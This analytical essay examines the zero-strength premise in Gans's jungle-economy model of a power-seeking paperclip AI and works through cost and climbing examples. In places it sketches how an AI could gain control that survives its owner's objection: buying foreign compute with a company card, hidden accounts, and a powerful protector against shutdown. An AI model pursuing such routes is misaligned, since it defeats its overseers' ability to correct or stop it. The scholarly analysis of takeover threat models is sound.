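# Does a New AI Start with Zero Power? The Zero-Strength Premise in Power-Seeking Arguments

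## The premise that a new AI starts with zero strength

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI concern power-seeking. Roughly, they hold that a capable enough AI would do better at whatever task its makers set it if it had more resources and nobody could stop it, so it would try to gather resources and get rid of whoever stood in the way. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) turned the best-known of these arguments into a small mathematical model. He concluded that, under certain assumptions, the AI would choose not to build the means of taking over. One of his premises, covered in two sentences, is that a newly activated AI has no power, so its strength is zero.

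The premise that a new AI starts with zero strength is plausible because a newly switched-on program owns nothing, and the person who switched it on can switch it off again. But a system that can write, plan and persuade has useful abilities from the start, even without money. Whether the premise is reasonable therefore depends largely on what "strength" means in Gans's model, which makes sense only alongside the argument Gans was trying to test.

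### The paperclip argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the paperclip thought experiment in 2003 and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An engineer builds an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The goal isn't hostile, but the AI can learn, it becomes far more intelligent than any person, and no number of paperclips is enough. It finds ways to make paperclips out of more and more materials, takes those materials away from every other use, and treats people who might interfere as a threat to production. A modest target may not help much. Bostrom argues that an AI with a goal of exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it could keep spending resources on checking forever.

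The paperclips stand for any goal, and the story does not describe current systems. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) say that large language models differ from the AIs in the classic arguments, which have arbitrary and hard-to-comprehend goals. But they think the newer systems carry their own risks.

The story rests on a more general thesis, instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Money, raw materials, computing time and continued existence would help an agent make paperclips or cure a disease. Inoue (2026), in a workshop paper on machine ethics, gives self-preservation as an example of a secondary goal that the theory predicts for highly advanced AIs regardless of their main objective. Self-improvement is another candidate, but it is disputed.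 Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, agrees that the classic arguments take it for granted but argues that the incentives are more complicated. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about what an AI would have reason to want, and it doesn't establish what the AI could get.

The control problem is the problem of activating an agent with different interests that may become too strong to restrain. In Bostrom's version, the people building a superintelligence want to avoid being harmed by it. They have to act before it becomes too strong for them to control, and they can work on what it is able to do or on what it wants. Economists study a milder form, the principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another with different aims, as an owner relies on a manager. Gans argues that the economists' usual remedies are imperfect and cannot eliminate large-scale risks, so the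 only sure protection against a powerful agent is to give it no agency.

### The jungle economy

In most economic models, people trade because each side gains. These models are a poor fit for a superintelligence that might prefer to take things rather than trade for them. Gans therefore uses the jungle economy, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2007. In a jungle economy, power determines who gets what, and there is no voluntary exchange.

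Gans's jungle contains a continuum of people, one at every strength s from 0, the weakest, to 1, the strongest. Strength is an agent's rank in the ability to take resources, and an agent can seize everything held by anyone with a lower s. The person at rank s starts with an amount f(s) of a single resource. The jungle also contains one AI, which starts with no resources and is never made worse off by having more. The world's resources, including any that belong to nobody, total X.

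Gans keeps several of Piccione and Rubinstein's simplifications. The basic model leaves out where strength comes from. A stronger agent gives up none of its own resources when it takes someone else's. Agents cannot form coalitions, so weak agents cannot combine against a strong one. In the original version, a strong agent could take from only one weaker agent, but Houba, Luttens and Weikard removed that limit in 2017, and Gans follows them. An allocation of resources is an equilibrium when no agent could make itself better off by taking from weaker agents.

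Proposition 1 then follows. Suppose the AI's strength is greater than 1, so that it outranks every human, and that it could still use a little more even if it had all of X. Then there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it the AI has everything. The proof, which Gans omits as trivial, is that if any person still held something, the AI could gain by taking it without giving anything up, so the allocation would not be an equilibrium.

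The AI in Proposition 1 starts with an endowment of zero, meaning it owns nothing, but it still ends up with the whole economy because its strength is above 1 and strength alone determines the outcome. So in this model, "a new AI owns nothing" and "a new AI has zero strength" are different claims, and the first by itself doesn't rule out the AI ending up with the whole economy.

### Where the strength comes from

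Proposition 1 captures how the paperclip story ends but doesn't explain how the AI got there, because Gans assumes the two things the ending requires, an unlimited appetite and a strength nobody can match. He then tries to account for each.

The appetite is the easier of the two. With current technology, making paperclips takes certain metals and some equipment, so the AI would have no use for most of the world and would leave it alone. But it could spend resources on research into making paperclips from other materials. It would keep doing so as long as each additional unit spent on research yielded more than one unit of usable material, possibly until everything was worth taking.

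Strength needs its own explanation. In Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), the blog post in which Gans announced the paper, he put the gap in plain terms: the AI needs a way to get resources out of the hands of the people who currently have them, and the paperclip argument quietly assumes that it can improve itself until it has one. The paper asks what the AI has before any such improvement. On activation, Gans writes, the AI will have a goal and will learn how to pursue it, but it will lack "any special means of appropriating resources" and any special means of stopping others from appropriating its own. Then comes the number. "One could argue that, at the moment of creation," the AI's strength is s = 0. From there it has to learn how to take, and pay for the learning, much as it learns to manufacture. (The climb can still end with the AI on top,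 under conditions that Gans sets out in his Proposition 2.)

How much hangs on the zero becomes clear from his formal definition of a control problem. Someone of strength s switches on an AI of strength s_A. That person has a control problem when:

- the two have different interests;
- the AI's ideal quantity of resources is more than everything held at or below the person's own rank;
- the AI is the stronger of the two, s_A > s.

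If s_A = 0, the last condition fails for every human, even the weakest. So on this definition, nobody who activates a paperclip AI has a control problem at the moment of activation. The problem can arise only later, if the AI gains strength.

The argument relies heavily on a premise introduced with "one could argue", though Gans presented the whole argument tentatively. The Digitopoly post that accompanied the arXiv preprint in November 2017 described it as preliminary and not yet peer reviewed. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper, with the same passage about zero strength, as Working Paper 24352 in February 2018. The bureau circulates its working papers for comment without peer review. Gans published a journal version in *AI & Society*, volume 41, issue 4, in 2026. The working paper's wording of the premise therefore dates from before anyone was giving language models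 access to a web browser and a company's email.

But Gans drops this caution later in the working paper, in the proof of Proposition 3. This is the paper's main result, and it says that a paperclip AI would decline to activate a power-accumulation AI (a specialist whose only goal is to gain strength). In the proof, Gans reminds the reader that any AI other than such a specialist is "assumed to have power of 0", which he had earlier presented only as something one could argue. The assumption also covers a longer period. The two sentences that introduced the zero were about the moment of creation, whereas the AI in the proof understands how to improve itself and can foresee what would follow, so it has presumably been learning for a while. Gans does remark that the main result can hold without an exact zero if the conditions of Proposition 2 are met, but his proof is for an AI with literally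 no power.

### What the zero contains

The premise that a new AI starts with zero strength combines at least three claims, some safer to assume than others: that the AI cannot take anything, that it cannot defend anything, and that having no special power amounts to having no power.

Start with taking. In the jungle, an agent at s = 0 has nobody below it and so can seize nothing. It matters that the figure is zero and not merely small. Suppose, for illustration, that people hold all the resources there are and hold them evenly. An AI that started at s = 0.1 could then take a tenth of everything on its first day, for free, and would have that tenth to spend on becoming stronger. An AI at zero gets nothing. (Gans also drops the unclaimed resources by this stage of the paper and lets people hold the whole of X, so there is nothing lying around for a powerless AI to pick up.)

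There is a sensible case for assuming that a new AI has little or no ability to take resources from others. Someone who wants paperclips has no reason to make the AI good at robbery, and developing that skill uses up resources. *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans's 2018 column, says that "nothing comes for free, even when you are an AI". But Gans defines power broadly. In the working paper, the technologies of appropriation range from innovative ways of trading to violence. In the column, power may also be an ability to persuade, and Gans tells readers who find this implausible that they haven't thought enough about what being really smart means. If persuasion is power, and intelligence brings the ability to persuade, then an AI that is already intelligent when first switched on starts with some power.

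Gans could reply that his AI is not yet intelligent in that way at activation, since it gets its goal first and learns afterwards. This works for the paperclip AI. It works less well for a language model, which does much of its learning before anyone puts it to work, when its developer trains it on an enormous amount of human writing. Whether a system is helpless "at the moment of creation" therefore depends on which moment counts as its creation.

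The claim about defence seems odd at first, because the AI begins with no resources to steal. It starts to matter once the AI acquires something, since nearly every human outranks it and could take that thing away. The jungle economy uses a single number, s, for both attack and defence, but outside the jungle these are quite different abilities. A pensioner with savings in a well-run bank is hard to rob but couldn't rob anyone. An AI could be very good at persuading people to send it money and still be easy to switch off. Another could be unable to get money from anyone but hard to switch off, because a business has come to depend on it. Neither system has an obvious value of s between 0 and 1.

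The step from "no special means" to "no means" is the shakiest. An ordinary person has no special means of appropriating resources, but she isn't powerless. She can work for wages, bargain, borrow, lock her door and call the police. Gans's model also gives ordinary people power. It spreads humans over the whole range of strength, so the person in the middle, at s = 0.5, could take everything that half the population owns. An AI with unexceptional strength would be somewhere around the middle too. Gans also mentions that the usual version of the paperclip argument places every human at s = 0. Under that convention, an AI without special powers would be as strong as any human, so it wouldn't be at everyone's mercy.

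The column describes only two states, one in which the AI lacks power and people can control it, and one in which it has power and can control them. Anything short of overwhelming force therefore counts as powerlessness, which makes it easy to miss the slide from limited power to none. The paper's treatment of trade is also unsettled. It lists innovative trading as a way to gain strength, yet Gans also expects an AI that never gains any strength to keep collecting resources through voluntary trade. An AI that can earn resources this way is not quite powerless, even if it cannot take them by force.

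To get to s = 0, Gans would need to add that a new AI lacks the ordinary means as well as the special ones. That is plausible for some of the ordinary means. A person's savings are safe partly because a bank keeps the account and a court will enforce her claim to it, and no court does that for a program. But bargaining, bluffing and asking for help depend mostly on a person's skill with words, and a new AI may be good at them as soon as someone switches it on.

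## Strength, capability, access and authority

An AI's strength in Gans's sense depends not only on its skill with words but also on who is listening, what it can access, and what happens when somebody tries to stop it. In ordinary speech "power" covers all of this, so it is easy to miss that a new AI can have a great deal of one kind and none of another.

Suppose an office safe holds a diamond. A retired locksmith has the capability to open it, given her tools and an hour alone with it, but she is at home and has neither. The night cleaner has access because he has a pass to the room, but he has no idea how to open the safe. The diamond's owner lives abroad, has no pass and has forgotten the combination, but she has authority because the police would look for the diamond if it went missing and a court would order its return. A local gangster can't crack safes, has never been inside the building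 and has no claim to the diamond, but he has strength because the office manager is so frightened of him that she would bring it to him if he asked.

For an AI, the four notions are as follows:

- capability is what the system could do if it had suitable tools and opportunities;
- access is the tools, accounts, networks and people it can reach in its actual setting;
- authority is a recognised right to decide or to own, which others will enforce;
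- strength, as in the jungle model, is its rank in the ability to take resources.

The gangster has no skill with safes, no pass and no right to the diamond, but he still has some capability and access, because he is good at frightening people and can reach the manager. Gans's model doesn't specify where strength comes from, so an agent in the jungle can have strength without capability, access or authority. Outside the jungle, strength has to come from something, usually some mixture of those three.

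### Power to and power over

Social theorists have long disagreed about a similar distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sets out. Some define power as power over other people. Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Others define power as power to do something. Thomas Hobbes described it as a person's present means of obtaining some future good, which needn't involve anyone else.

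One view is that power over others is a kind of ability, the ability to impose your will. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg thought power over others and ability were fundamentally different concepts and that combining them was a mistake. In 1974 Steven Lukes rejected "power-to", the idea of power as ability, because it hid the conflict that makes power worth studying, but by 2005 he had changed his mind and was describing power as a potentiality that may never be realised.

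Strength in the jungle is an extreme form of power over, because it is all or nothing. Capability is closer to power to. The locksmith has the second kind with respect to safes and, as far as anyone knows, none of the first. (Hannah Arendt's notion of power has no place in the jungle at all. She separated power from both strength and authority, and defined it as the human ability to act in concert, whereas Gans's agents cannot form coalitions.)

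Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine it. On that definition, an AI could have a lot of power over what a company's website says and none over whether the company keeps running the AI, so a single number between 0 and 1 can't record both.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, find a similar ambiguity in arguments about AI. Their "resource control power" is the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control resources that matter to humanity. It includes directing other people's decisions and is the concept closest to strength. Their "goal robust power" means being well placed to reach your own goal whatever happens. A traveller who can pay for a taxi if the bus breaks down has more of this power than one who can't, but she hasn't taken anything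 from anyone. Levinstein and Rushing don't start their AI at zero either. They give it some initial powers unrelated to thinking, perhaps including internet access, but allow that it might have no money or physical presence.

### What a system could do and what its setting allows

The difference between the locksmith at home and the locksmith beside the safe is familiar from work on human abilities. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates it by distinguishing "Jian can hit a homerun" from "Jian can hit a homerun on the next pitch". The first claim can be true while Jian is asleep.

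Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024) give a more detailed version for AI systems in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They list what auditors should check before a system does damage, including its "affordances", the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its surroundings offer. This is roughly what access means here. They sort capabilities into three sets. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any possible affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could eventually get for itself. A language model may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web it can find a calculator, so the sum is within its reachable capabilities.

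"Zero at creation" could refer to any of the three. Zero absolute capability would mean a system that could do nothing useful under any circumstances, which might describe a model before training but not one that anyone would use. Zero contextual capability is possible. If a developer trains a model, stores it and never loads it, the model can't do anything, however much it learned. A model still in training on a fixed collection of text is nearly as confined, since it can only output predictions for that text, though its absolute capabilities may be growing a great deal.

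A model that nobody is using has zero contextual capabilities, but Gans's premise concerns an AI that someone has activated. The owner of an activated AI has to give it some input and do something with its output, so its contextual capabilities are above zero, though they may still be far too limited for it to take anything.

Reachable capabilities are harder to limit. An AI with a web browser and no bank account has no money, but it may be able to open an account by filling in an online form, so calling it powerless is somewhat misleading. Gans assumes zero strength only at the moment of creation. That premise can hold even if the system can reach much more an hour later, but in that case it isn't very reassuring. Sharkey and colleagues point out that distributing a system more widely can suddenly increase what it can do, even if its absolute capabilities stay the same. They recommend auditing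 decisions that expand a system's affordances.

### Turner's measure of power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence is. He said it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel tells the story to show how intelligence gets conflated with power. The warning applies here because the best-known mathematical definition of power in AI research uses almost the same words as his definition of intelligence.

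*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It uses a Markov decision process, a model of an agent moving between a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function R, which represents the agent's goal, gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so that a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one now.

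For a given goal, the optimal value V*(x) is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent can expect if it starts in state x and makes the best possible choices from then on. Turner and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows the goal, so they average over many possible goals. (They call the state s, which here would invite confusion with strength, so it is x below.) Their definition is:

POWER(x, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over goals R of [V*(x) − R(x)]

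The formula subtracts R(x) because the agent had no control over being in x. Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that power should reflect only the ability to shape future states. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, a state the agent can never leave, the agent collects the same reward R forever, which adds up to R / (1 − γ). Subtracting the first R leaves γR / (1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ gives R. The average of R is 1/2, so a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can instead stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it will choose whichever state has the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the agent's current state has a POWER of 2/3. With nine such states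 to choose from, all one step away, it would be 9/10.

Turner and colleagues often represent an AI that someone has shut down as an agent stuck in a dead end. This agent scores 1/2 only because the rewards run from 0 to 1. If they ran from −1/2 to 1/2 instead, the dead end would score 0 and the state with two options would score 1/6. The scores matter for comparing states, and Turner and colleagues say they treat power-seeking as relative.

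On this account, the natural meaning of "zero at creation" is that a new AI has no more influence over the future than one that is already off. That would be true if nothing the AI did made any difference, but it can't be true of an AI whose answers someone acts on, because different answers lead to different futures. The owner's off switch lowers the AI's POWER by blocking many of those futures, but while the AI is running it still has more options than one that is off.

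This doesn't refute Gans, because POWER doesn't measure strength. POWER is a form of "power to", and its formula contains no rivals. One agent's POWER can rise without anyone else's falling, whereas strength is a rank, so nobody can move up without passing someone. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

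POWER is more like access than capability, because it roughly measures what an agent's position offers, not how skilled the agent is. The standard formula assumes the best possible choices, so a grandmaster and a beginner in the same chess position have the same POWER. An appendix to the paper relaxes this assumption.

### Limiting power without limiting capability

If capability doesn't give an AI power by itself, people may be able to control its power without holding back its capability. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, describes the essay as a challenge to notions of AI as an existential threat and notes that it compares AI to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them. They argue that adoption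 in high-stakes fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators slow it down. For example, a hospital won't let a program prescribe drugs just because it did well in a medical exam.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, describes a long causal chain between increases in AI capability and effects on society, in which the benefits and risks arise when someone deploys the AI. People can intervene at many points along such a chain. For example, a company can withhold passwords, cap spending, or require a human signature. The principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, similarly gives each program only the access its job requires.

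Here "zero at creation" would mean that an AI has no power until somebody gives it some. This is roughly true of a model that nobody has deployed, and it is probably the most defensible reading of Gans's premise. But on this reading, whether a new AI has zero strength depends more on how careful its owner is than on the AI being new. If the owner gives it passwords on its first day, it already has some power that day.

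The chain of approvals may also become shorter. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, concedes that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. If AI systems become useful enough, their owners will have reasons to shorten the chain, since each approval takes time. Capability and power would still be distinct, but shortening the chain might remove the limits on the systems' power.

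### Five cases

The table applies the four notions to two people, a baby and two AI systems. Gans combines the questions in the last two columns into a single number.

| Case | What it has | What it lacks | Can it take? | Can it defend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion strategist in a locked room | Capability | Access | No | No |
| Infant heir | Authority | Capability | No | Yes, through others |
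| System administrator on the first day | Access and ordinary skill | Any right to use the access for herself | Yes | Briefly, unless she prepares |
| Chatbot without tools that a head of government consults | Capability and one important reader | Tools and authority | Only by persuasion | Only by persuasion |
| Software agent with a company payment card | Access and limited permission to spend | Ownership | Up to the card's limit | Usually not |

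The imprisoned strategist is the best example of zero strength. She may be able to plan a war, but she can't get herself food or stop a guard from taking her watch. The example is weaker once someone comes to her for advice, because she then has something to bargain with and someone to deceive. This is a problem for an AI's owner, because an AI that nobody may talk to is useless, and the owner has to allow some contact to get anything out of it.

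An infant heir owns an estate but is physically helpless. She has no power on Gilabert's definition, since she can't voluntarily determine anything about the estate, yet her property is fairly safe because trustees and courts protect it. In the jungle she would be at s = 0 and lose everything at once. Nobody could predict her wealth at twenty from her strength alone. A new AI is nearly the opposite, since it has plenty of ability but no authority.

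A system administrator, who looks after a company's computers, can have power on her first day, which is a problem for the view that power takes time to acquire. She may have no allies at the company and no special talent, but she can read the chief executive's email and lock half the staff out of their accounts. Her strength, if it counts as strength, comes with the job. Her employer can revoke her access, provided that someone else still has an administrator's password.

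Whether the chatbot has power can depend on whether we use Dahl's definition or Weber's. If its advice leads the head of government to cancel a dam she would otherwise have built, it has power over her on Dahl's definition. But it can't get its way against her resistance, so it may have none on Weber's. Either way, it can't seize any resources. How much it can defend also depends on her. If she comes to rely on it and forbids the company that runs it to switch it off, it has a very strong protector. Gans's model can't represent such an alliance.

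When the software agent buys the printer paper it was asked to order, it takes nothing from the company, because the company agreed to the purchase. Spending the company's money on something it would never have approved is appropriation. But the company can cancel the card and dispute the charge, and the goods are probably in its own warehouse.

### When lent access counts as strength

The administrator and the software agent both use access that belongs to someone else, and it would be a mistake to count either all or none of it as their own strength. A valet parking a customer's Ferrari isn't rich, but he is able to steal the car.

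A reasonable test of whether lent access counts as strength is to imagine that the owner objects. She cancels the card, changes the passwords, restores the backups, calls the bank and, if necessary, goes to court. The access counts as strength only if the AI can turn it into something it can still use after all this.

Suppose the software agent has a card with a $10,000 limit. It spends $6,000 on computing time in the company's own account and $3,000 on prepaid computing time from a foreign supplier that serves anyone with the password, and it gives $1,000 to charity. When the company finds out, it closes its own account, and the agent loses the $6,000 worth of computing. The charity keeps its $1,000, which leaves the company poorer but gives the agent nothing. If the foreign supplier refuses to cancel and the agent can keep running there, the remaining $3,000 passes the test, because the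 agent has taken something from its owner and kept it against the owner's will, which an agent at s = 0 cannot do.

The administrator passes if she has created an account that her employer can't find, or if she has changed everyone else's password so that nobody can remove her. The chatbot passes if the head of government would protect it from the company that runs it. An AI whose owner can reverse everything it does fails the test, however many accounts and tools it has. This is the best reason to think that Gans's assumption of zero strength could be roughly right even for an AI with a lot of access.

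But harm can be complete before the owner objects. If the head of government orders an air strike because the chatbot advised it, switching the chatbot off the next morning won't bring back the people it killed. Similarly, an administrator who wipes a hospital's only copy of its patient records has no strength by the test, because she gains nothing that survives her dismissal, but dismissing her doesn't restore the records.

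One reply is that strength was never supposed to measure harm. Gans asks whether an AI could gather the world's resources for itself, and an AI that causes a disaster and is then switched off hasn't gathered any. That reply is fair, but it doesn't cover influence that outlasts the AI. Suppose the chatbot's goal is paperclips, and it persuades the head of government to sign a binding twenty-year contract for an enormous paperclip factory. If the company deletes the chatbot a week later, the factory still gets built, even though the chatbot never owned anything, defended anything or outranked anyone.

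The test also assumes that the owner notices. Something that lasts only because nobody has looked for it hasn't survived an objection, but an AI can still use it until somebody looks. For example, a software agent could reach the limit on a company's card in a few minutes, while the company might check the statement only once a month.

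## How an AI could rise from zero strength in economic models

Gans doesn't expect his AI to stay at zero strength, and the next part of his model lets it spend resources to become stronger. A weak start therefore protects everyone else only to the extent that gaining strength is hard.

### Buying strength

The climb in Gans's model depends on f(s), the holdings of a person of strength s, and on c(y), the cost to the AI of reaching strength y. The cost never falls as y rises, and c is convex, which means that each step up costs at least as much as the one before. An AI that reaches y can take everything that people below y hold, which is the integral of f from 0 to y. After paying for its strength, it has this much left:

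∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI chooses the y that gives it the highest payoff from that amount. It has no taste for power as such. Strength appears nowhere in its payoff, and it buys strength for the same reason that a burglar buys a crowbar. (At this stage the AI does its own climbing. Gans later assumes that it would have to delegate the job to another AI.)

Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to choose y = 1 and take everything:

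- Condition (i) is that f′(s) ≤ c″(s) for all s, and f(1) > c′(1). As the AI climbs, the price of a further step rises at least as fast as the next person's holdings, but even at the very top the last person holds more than the last step costs.
- Condition (ii) is that f(s) > c′(s) for all s. Every person holds more than it costs the AI to take the step that puts them within reach.

The first condition is a special case of the second. If the gap between what the next person holds and what the next step costs never widens on the way up, and is still positive at the top, it must have been positive at every step. Both conditions therefore require that robbing the next person is always profitable.

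An AI may not gain by becoming strong enough to take everyone's resources. Suppose everyone holds the same amount, the total is 1, and reaching strength y uses up c(y) = y² in resources. Adding strength then uses resources at a rate of 2y, which matches the gain from taking the next person's holdings at y = 0.5. The AI therefore uses 0.25 to build strength, takes 0.5 from the weaker half of humanity and leaves the stronger half alone. It still has a use for the stronger half's resources, but taking them would use up more than it gained.

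### Paying for the next step

An AI may also have good reason to go to the top and be unable to afford the journey, like a prospector who has found gold and can't buy a shovel. Gans therefore adds a climbing condition. For every strength y on the way up,

∫₀^y f(s) ds > c(y + dy)

where dy is a small step. The left side is everything the AI has taken so far, and the right side is the total cost of its strength, including the next step. Since the AI has already spent c(y), this amounts to saying that whatever it has left must cover the price of the next step.

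Gans concludes that c(0) must be 0, so that the AI can take from the weakest person for free. He remarks that philosophers usually explain this by the AI's ability to persuade people or trade services with them. If the first step is free, condition (ii) holds and the cost curve is smooth, the AI can complete every step, because it starts without a debt and gains more from each step than the step costs, so it never runs out of money.

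The assumption that c(0) = 0 does not by itself let an AI rise from zero strength. It means only that being at the bottom costs nothing, and an agent at the bottom has nobody below it to rob. At y = 0 the climbing condition becomes 0 > c(dy), which can't be true because the cost of strength is never negative. An AI at exactly zero needs something else to start climbing, such as a short initial stretch that is completely free, a loan it can repay from its first theft, or a few resources of its own. If the cost rises smoothly from zero, the amount it needs can be arbitrarily small, so it matters little that Gans treats the first step as free, but a fixed cost at the start makes a much bigger difference.

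### An example with an entry cost

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not from Gans. Let f(s) = 2s, so that stronger people are richer and everyone's holdings add up to 1. An AI that reaches strength y can then take y². Let the cost of reaching y be c(y) = 0.5y².

The AI is left with y² − 0.5y² = 0.5y², which grows with y, so it does best by going to the top. It spends half the world's resources on strength and has the other half for paperclips. (The example doesn't quite meet either condition of Proposition 2. Condition (i) fails because f′ is 2 and c″ is only 1, and condition (ii) fails at the single point s = 0, where both sides are zero. Gans offers the conditions as sufficient, so full appropriation can be the best choice without them.)

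Adding a fixed entry cost of 0.1, which the AI has to pay before it can gain any strength, makes the cost function c(y) = 0.1 + 0.5y². The entry cost might be the price of the computing time the AI needs for its first research into how to take things. At y = 1, the AI takes 1, pays 0.6 and keeps 0.4. That is better than doing nothing, so full appropriation is still optimal. But an AI with no strength and no resources can't pay the 0.1, so it never begins.

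Starting strength would solve the problem. For very small steps, the climbing condition becomes y² > 0.1 + 0.5y², which is true when y is above the square root of 0.2, or about 0.447. An AI that starts above this level can seize more than a fifth of everything straight away, and that covers the bill. From there, each step leaves it richer. (Gans's formula charges the AI for all its strength, including any it started with. If it had to pay only the entry cost and the price of further strength, starting above about 0.316 would be enough.)

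An AI at zero strength could also rise if it had an endowment slightly above 0.1. It could pay the entry cost, take a small first step with what is left, and fund the rest of its rise with what it seizes. An AI with some starting strength s₀ needs a smaller endowment, of more than 0.1 − 0.5s₀².

| Starting strength | The endowment must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 |
| 0.3 | 0.055 |
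| 0.4 | 0.020 |
| About 0.447 | 0 |

So an AI that starts with no strength can still end up with everything if someone gives it a large enough endowment. Zero strength prevents it from gaining power only when its endowment is also small.

An entry cost of 0.1, a tenth of the world's resources, is very large. If it were 0.0001, the AI would need an endowment of just over 0.0001 or a starting strength of about 0.014. The required starting strength also depends on how much the weakest people own. If the entry cost is 0.1 and everyone owns the same amount, the required starting strength falls from 0.447 to about 0.106 because the weakest people then have more to take, while the required endowment is still 0.1.

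Proposition 2 doesn't account for an entry cost, because both of its conditions compare the cost of one more step with the gain from taking it. An entry cost of 0.6 would leave those comparisons unchanged, but taking everything would then cost 1.1 and bring in only 1.

An AI with an endowment but zero strength can't defend its money, so it has to either spend it before someone else tries to take it or find a stronger agent to protect it.

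### What the jungle leaves out

In the original jungle model, an endowment would not help the AI. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) shows that under the original assumptions it makes no difference who holds what at the start. Initial holdings affect only whom the strong take things from. Strength is fixed, so nobody can use wealth to become stronger.

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) deliberately treat strength as fixed, just as a standard market model takes people's initial property as given without explaining how they got it. Their model also leaves out any incentive to build more strength.

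Gans lets the AI's strength grow but keeps the humans' strength fixed, even as the AI overtakes them. This favors the AI. A bank that loses money to a thief buys better locks, and if people in the model could do the same, the AI's costs would rise as it grew stronger, perhaps faster than its takings.

A single cost curve also has to cover very different sources of strength. Piccione and Rubinstein mention physical force, charm, the seniority that earns someone the best office parking space, and the ability to persuade people to act against their own interests. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024), a book chapter that restates the model, again includes rank, rhetoric and charm. Someone with enough money can buy a gun in an afternoon but can't buy twenty years' seniority that quickly. An AI that is already persuasive may find early gains in strength very easy and a later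 gain impossible, however much it spends.

Piccione and Rubinstein also assume a limit on how much each agent can consume, because otherwise the strongest agent would get everything and the model would be uninteresting. Gans's paperclip AI may have no such limit, but the humans in his model need one. If every human's wants were unlimited, the strongest person would have taken everything before the AI arrived, and there would be no f(s) for the AI to rise through.

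### The cost of using strength

Gans's AI spends resources to become strong, but once it is strong, it can rob others without spending any more. Houba and colleagues explain that the weaker agent gives in because it knows it would certainly lose a fight. In his closing comments to the 2007 paper, Rubinstein adds that when information is complete, a stronger agent can persuade a weaker one to hand things over without resistance, and that societies often create rituals that help people recognise who is stronger.

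A new AI has no reputation or uniform to show people how strong it is, so they may fight back, and even the winner of a fight loses something. Suppose that in the example with the entry cost, a fifth of whatever the AI seizes is destroyed. The AI then has to start above about 0.577, not 0.447. If two fifths is destroyed, an AI that takes the whole world only breaks even.

Secure property rights have a similar effect. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) models a stronger agent who can use force over some allocations of goods, while property rights protect others. The two sides can then trade voluntarily, and the stronger agent uses force, or the threat of it, to get better terms. Houba and Luttens conclude that trade rarely starts from what an agent could get purely by taking.

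This is probably closer to what an AI of middling strength would face. It might be too weak to take a factory but strong enough to cause trouble for the owner, who would then sell it paperclips at a discount. In the original jungle model, an AI can't take part of what it wants by force and buy the rest.

### Coalitions

Coalitions are probably the jungle model's most important omission for an AI takeover. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude them, as standard market models do, and report that early results on coalitions suggest that stability "is a subtle issue". Gans also excludes them, so in Gans's model an AI very slightly stronger than the strongest person can take everything from eight billion people, because it faces them one at a time.

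We can't work out from the AI's rank how many people it would take to stop it. Suppose instead that strengths add up, each person has a strength of 1, and the AI has a strength of 1.5. The AI can beat any one person, but any two people together can beat it. It would need a strength of more than 1,000 to be safe from a thousand people acting together. The ban on coalitions therefore greatly exaggerates what a strong AI could do to humans who cooperate.

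They might not cooperate. In *Coalition formation under power relations*, Piccione and Razin (2009) study agents who care only about their place in a social ranking. Members of a stronger coalition rank above members of a weaker one, and within each coalition the stronger agents rank higher. In one example, seven agents are numbered from strongest to weakest, but their strengths are so close that a larger group always beats a smaller one. Agents 1, 3, 5 and 7 form the top coalition, agents 2 and 6 form the next, and agent 4 is alone.

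Agents 3, 5 and 7 can do better by expelling agent 1. Three agents still beat two, so each of the three moves up a place, and agent 1, the strongest in the society, drops from first to sixth. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin similarly find conditions under which the most powerful individuals are not in the ruling coalition.

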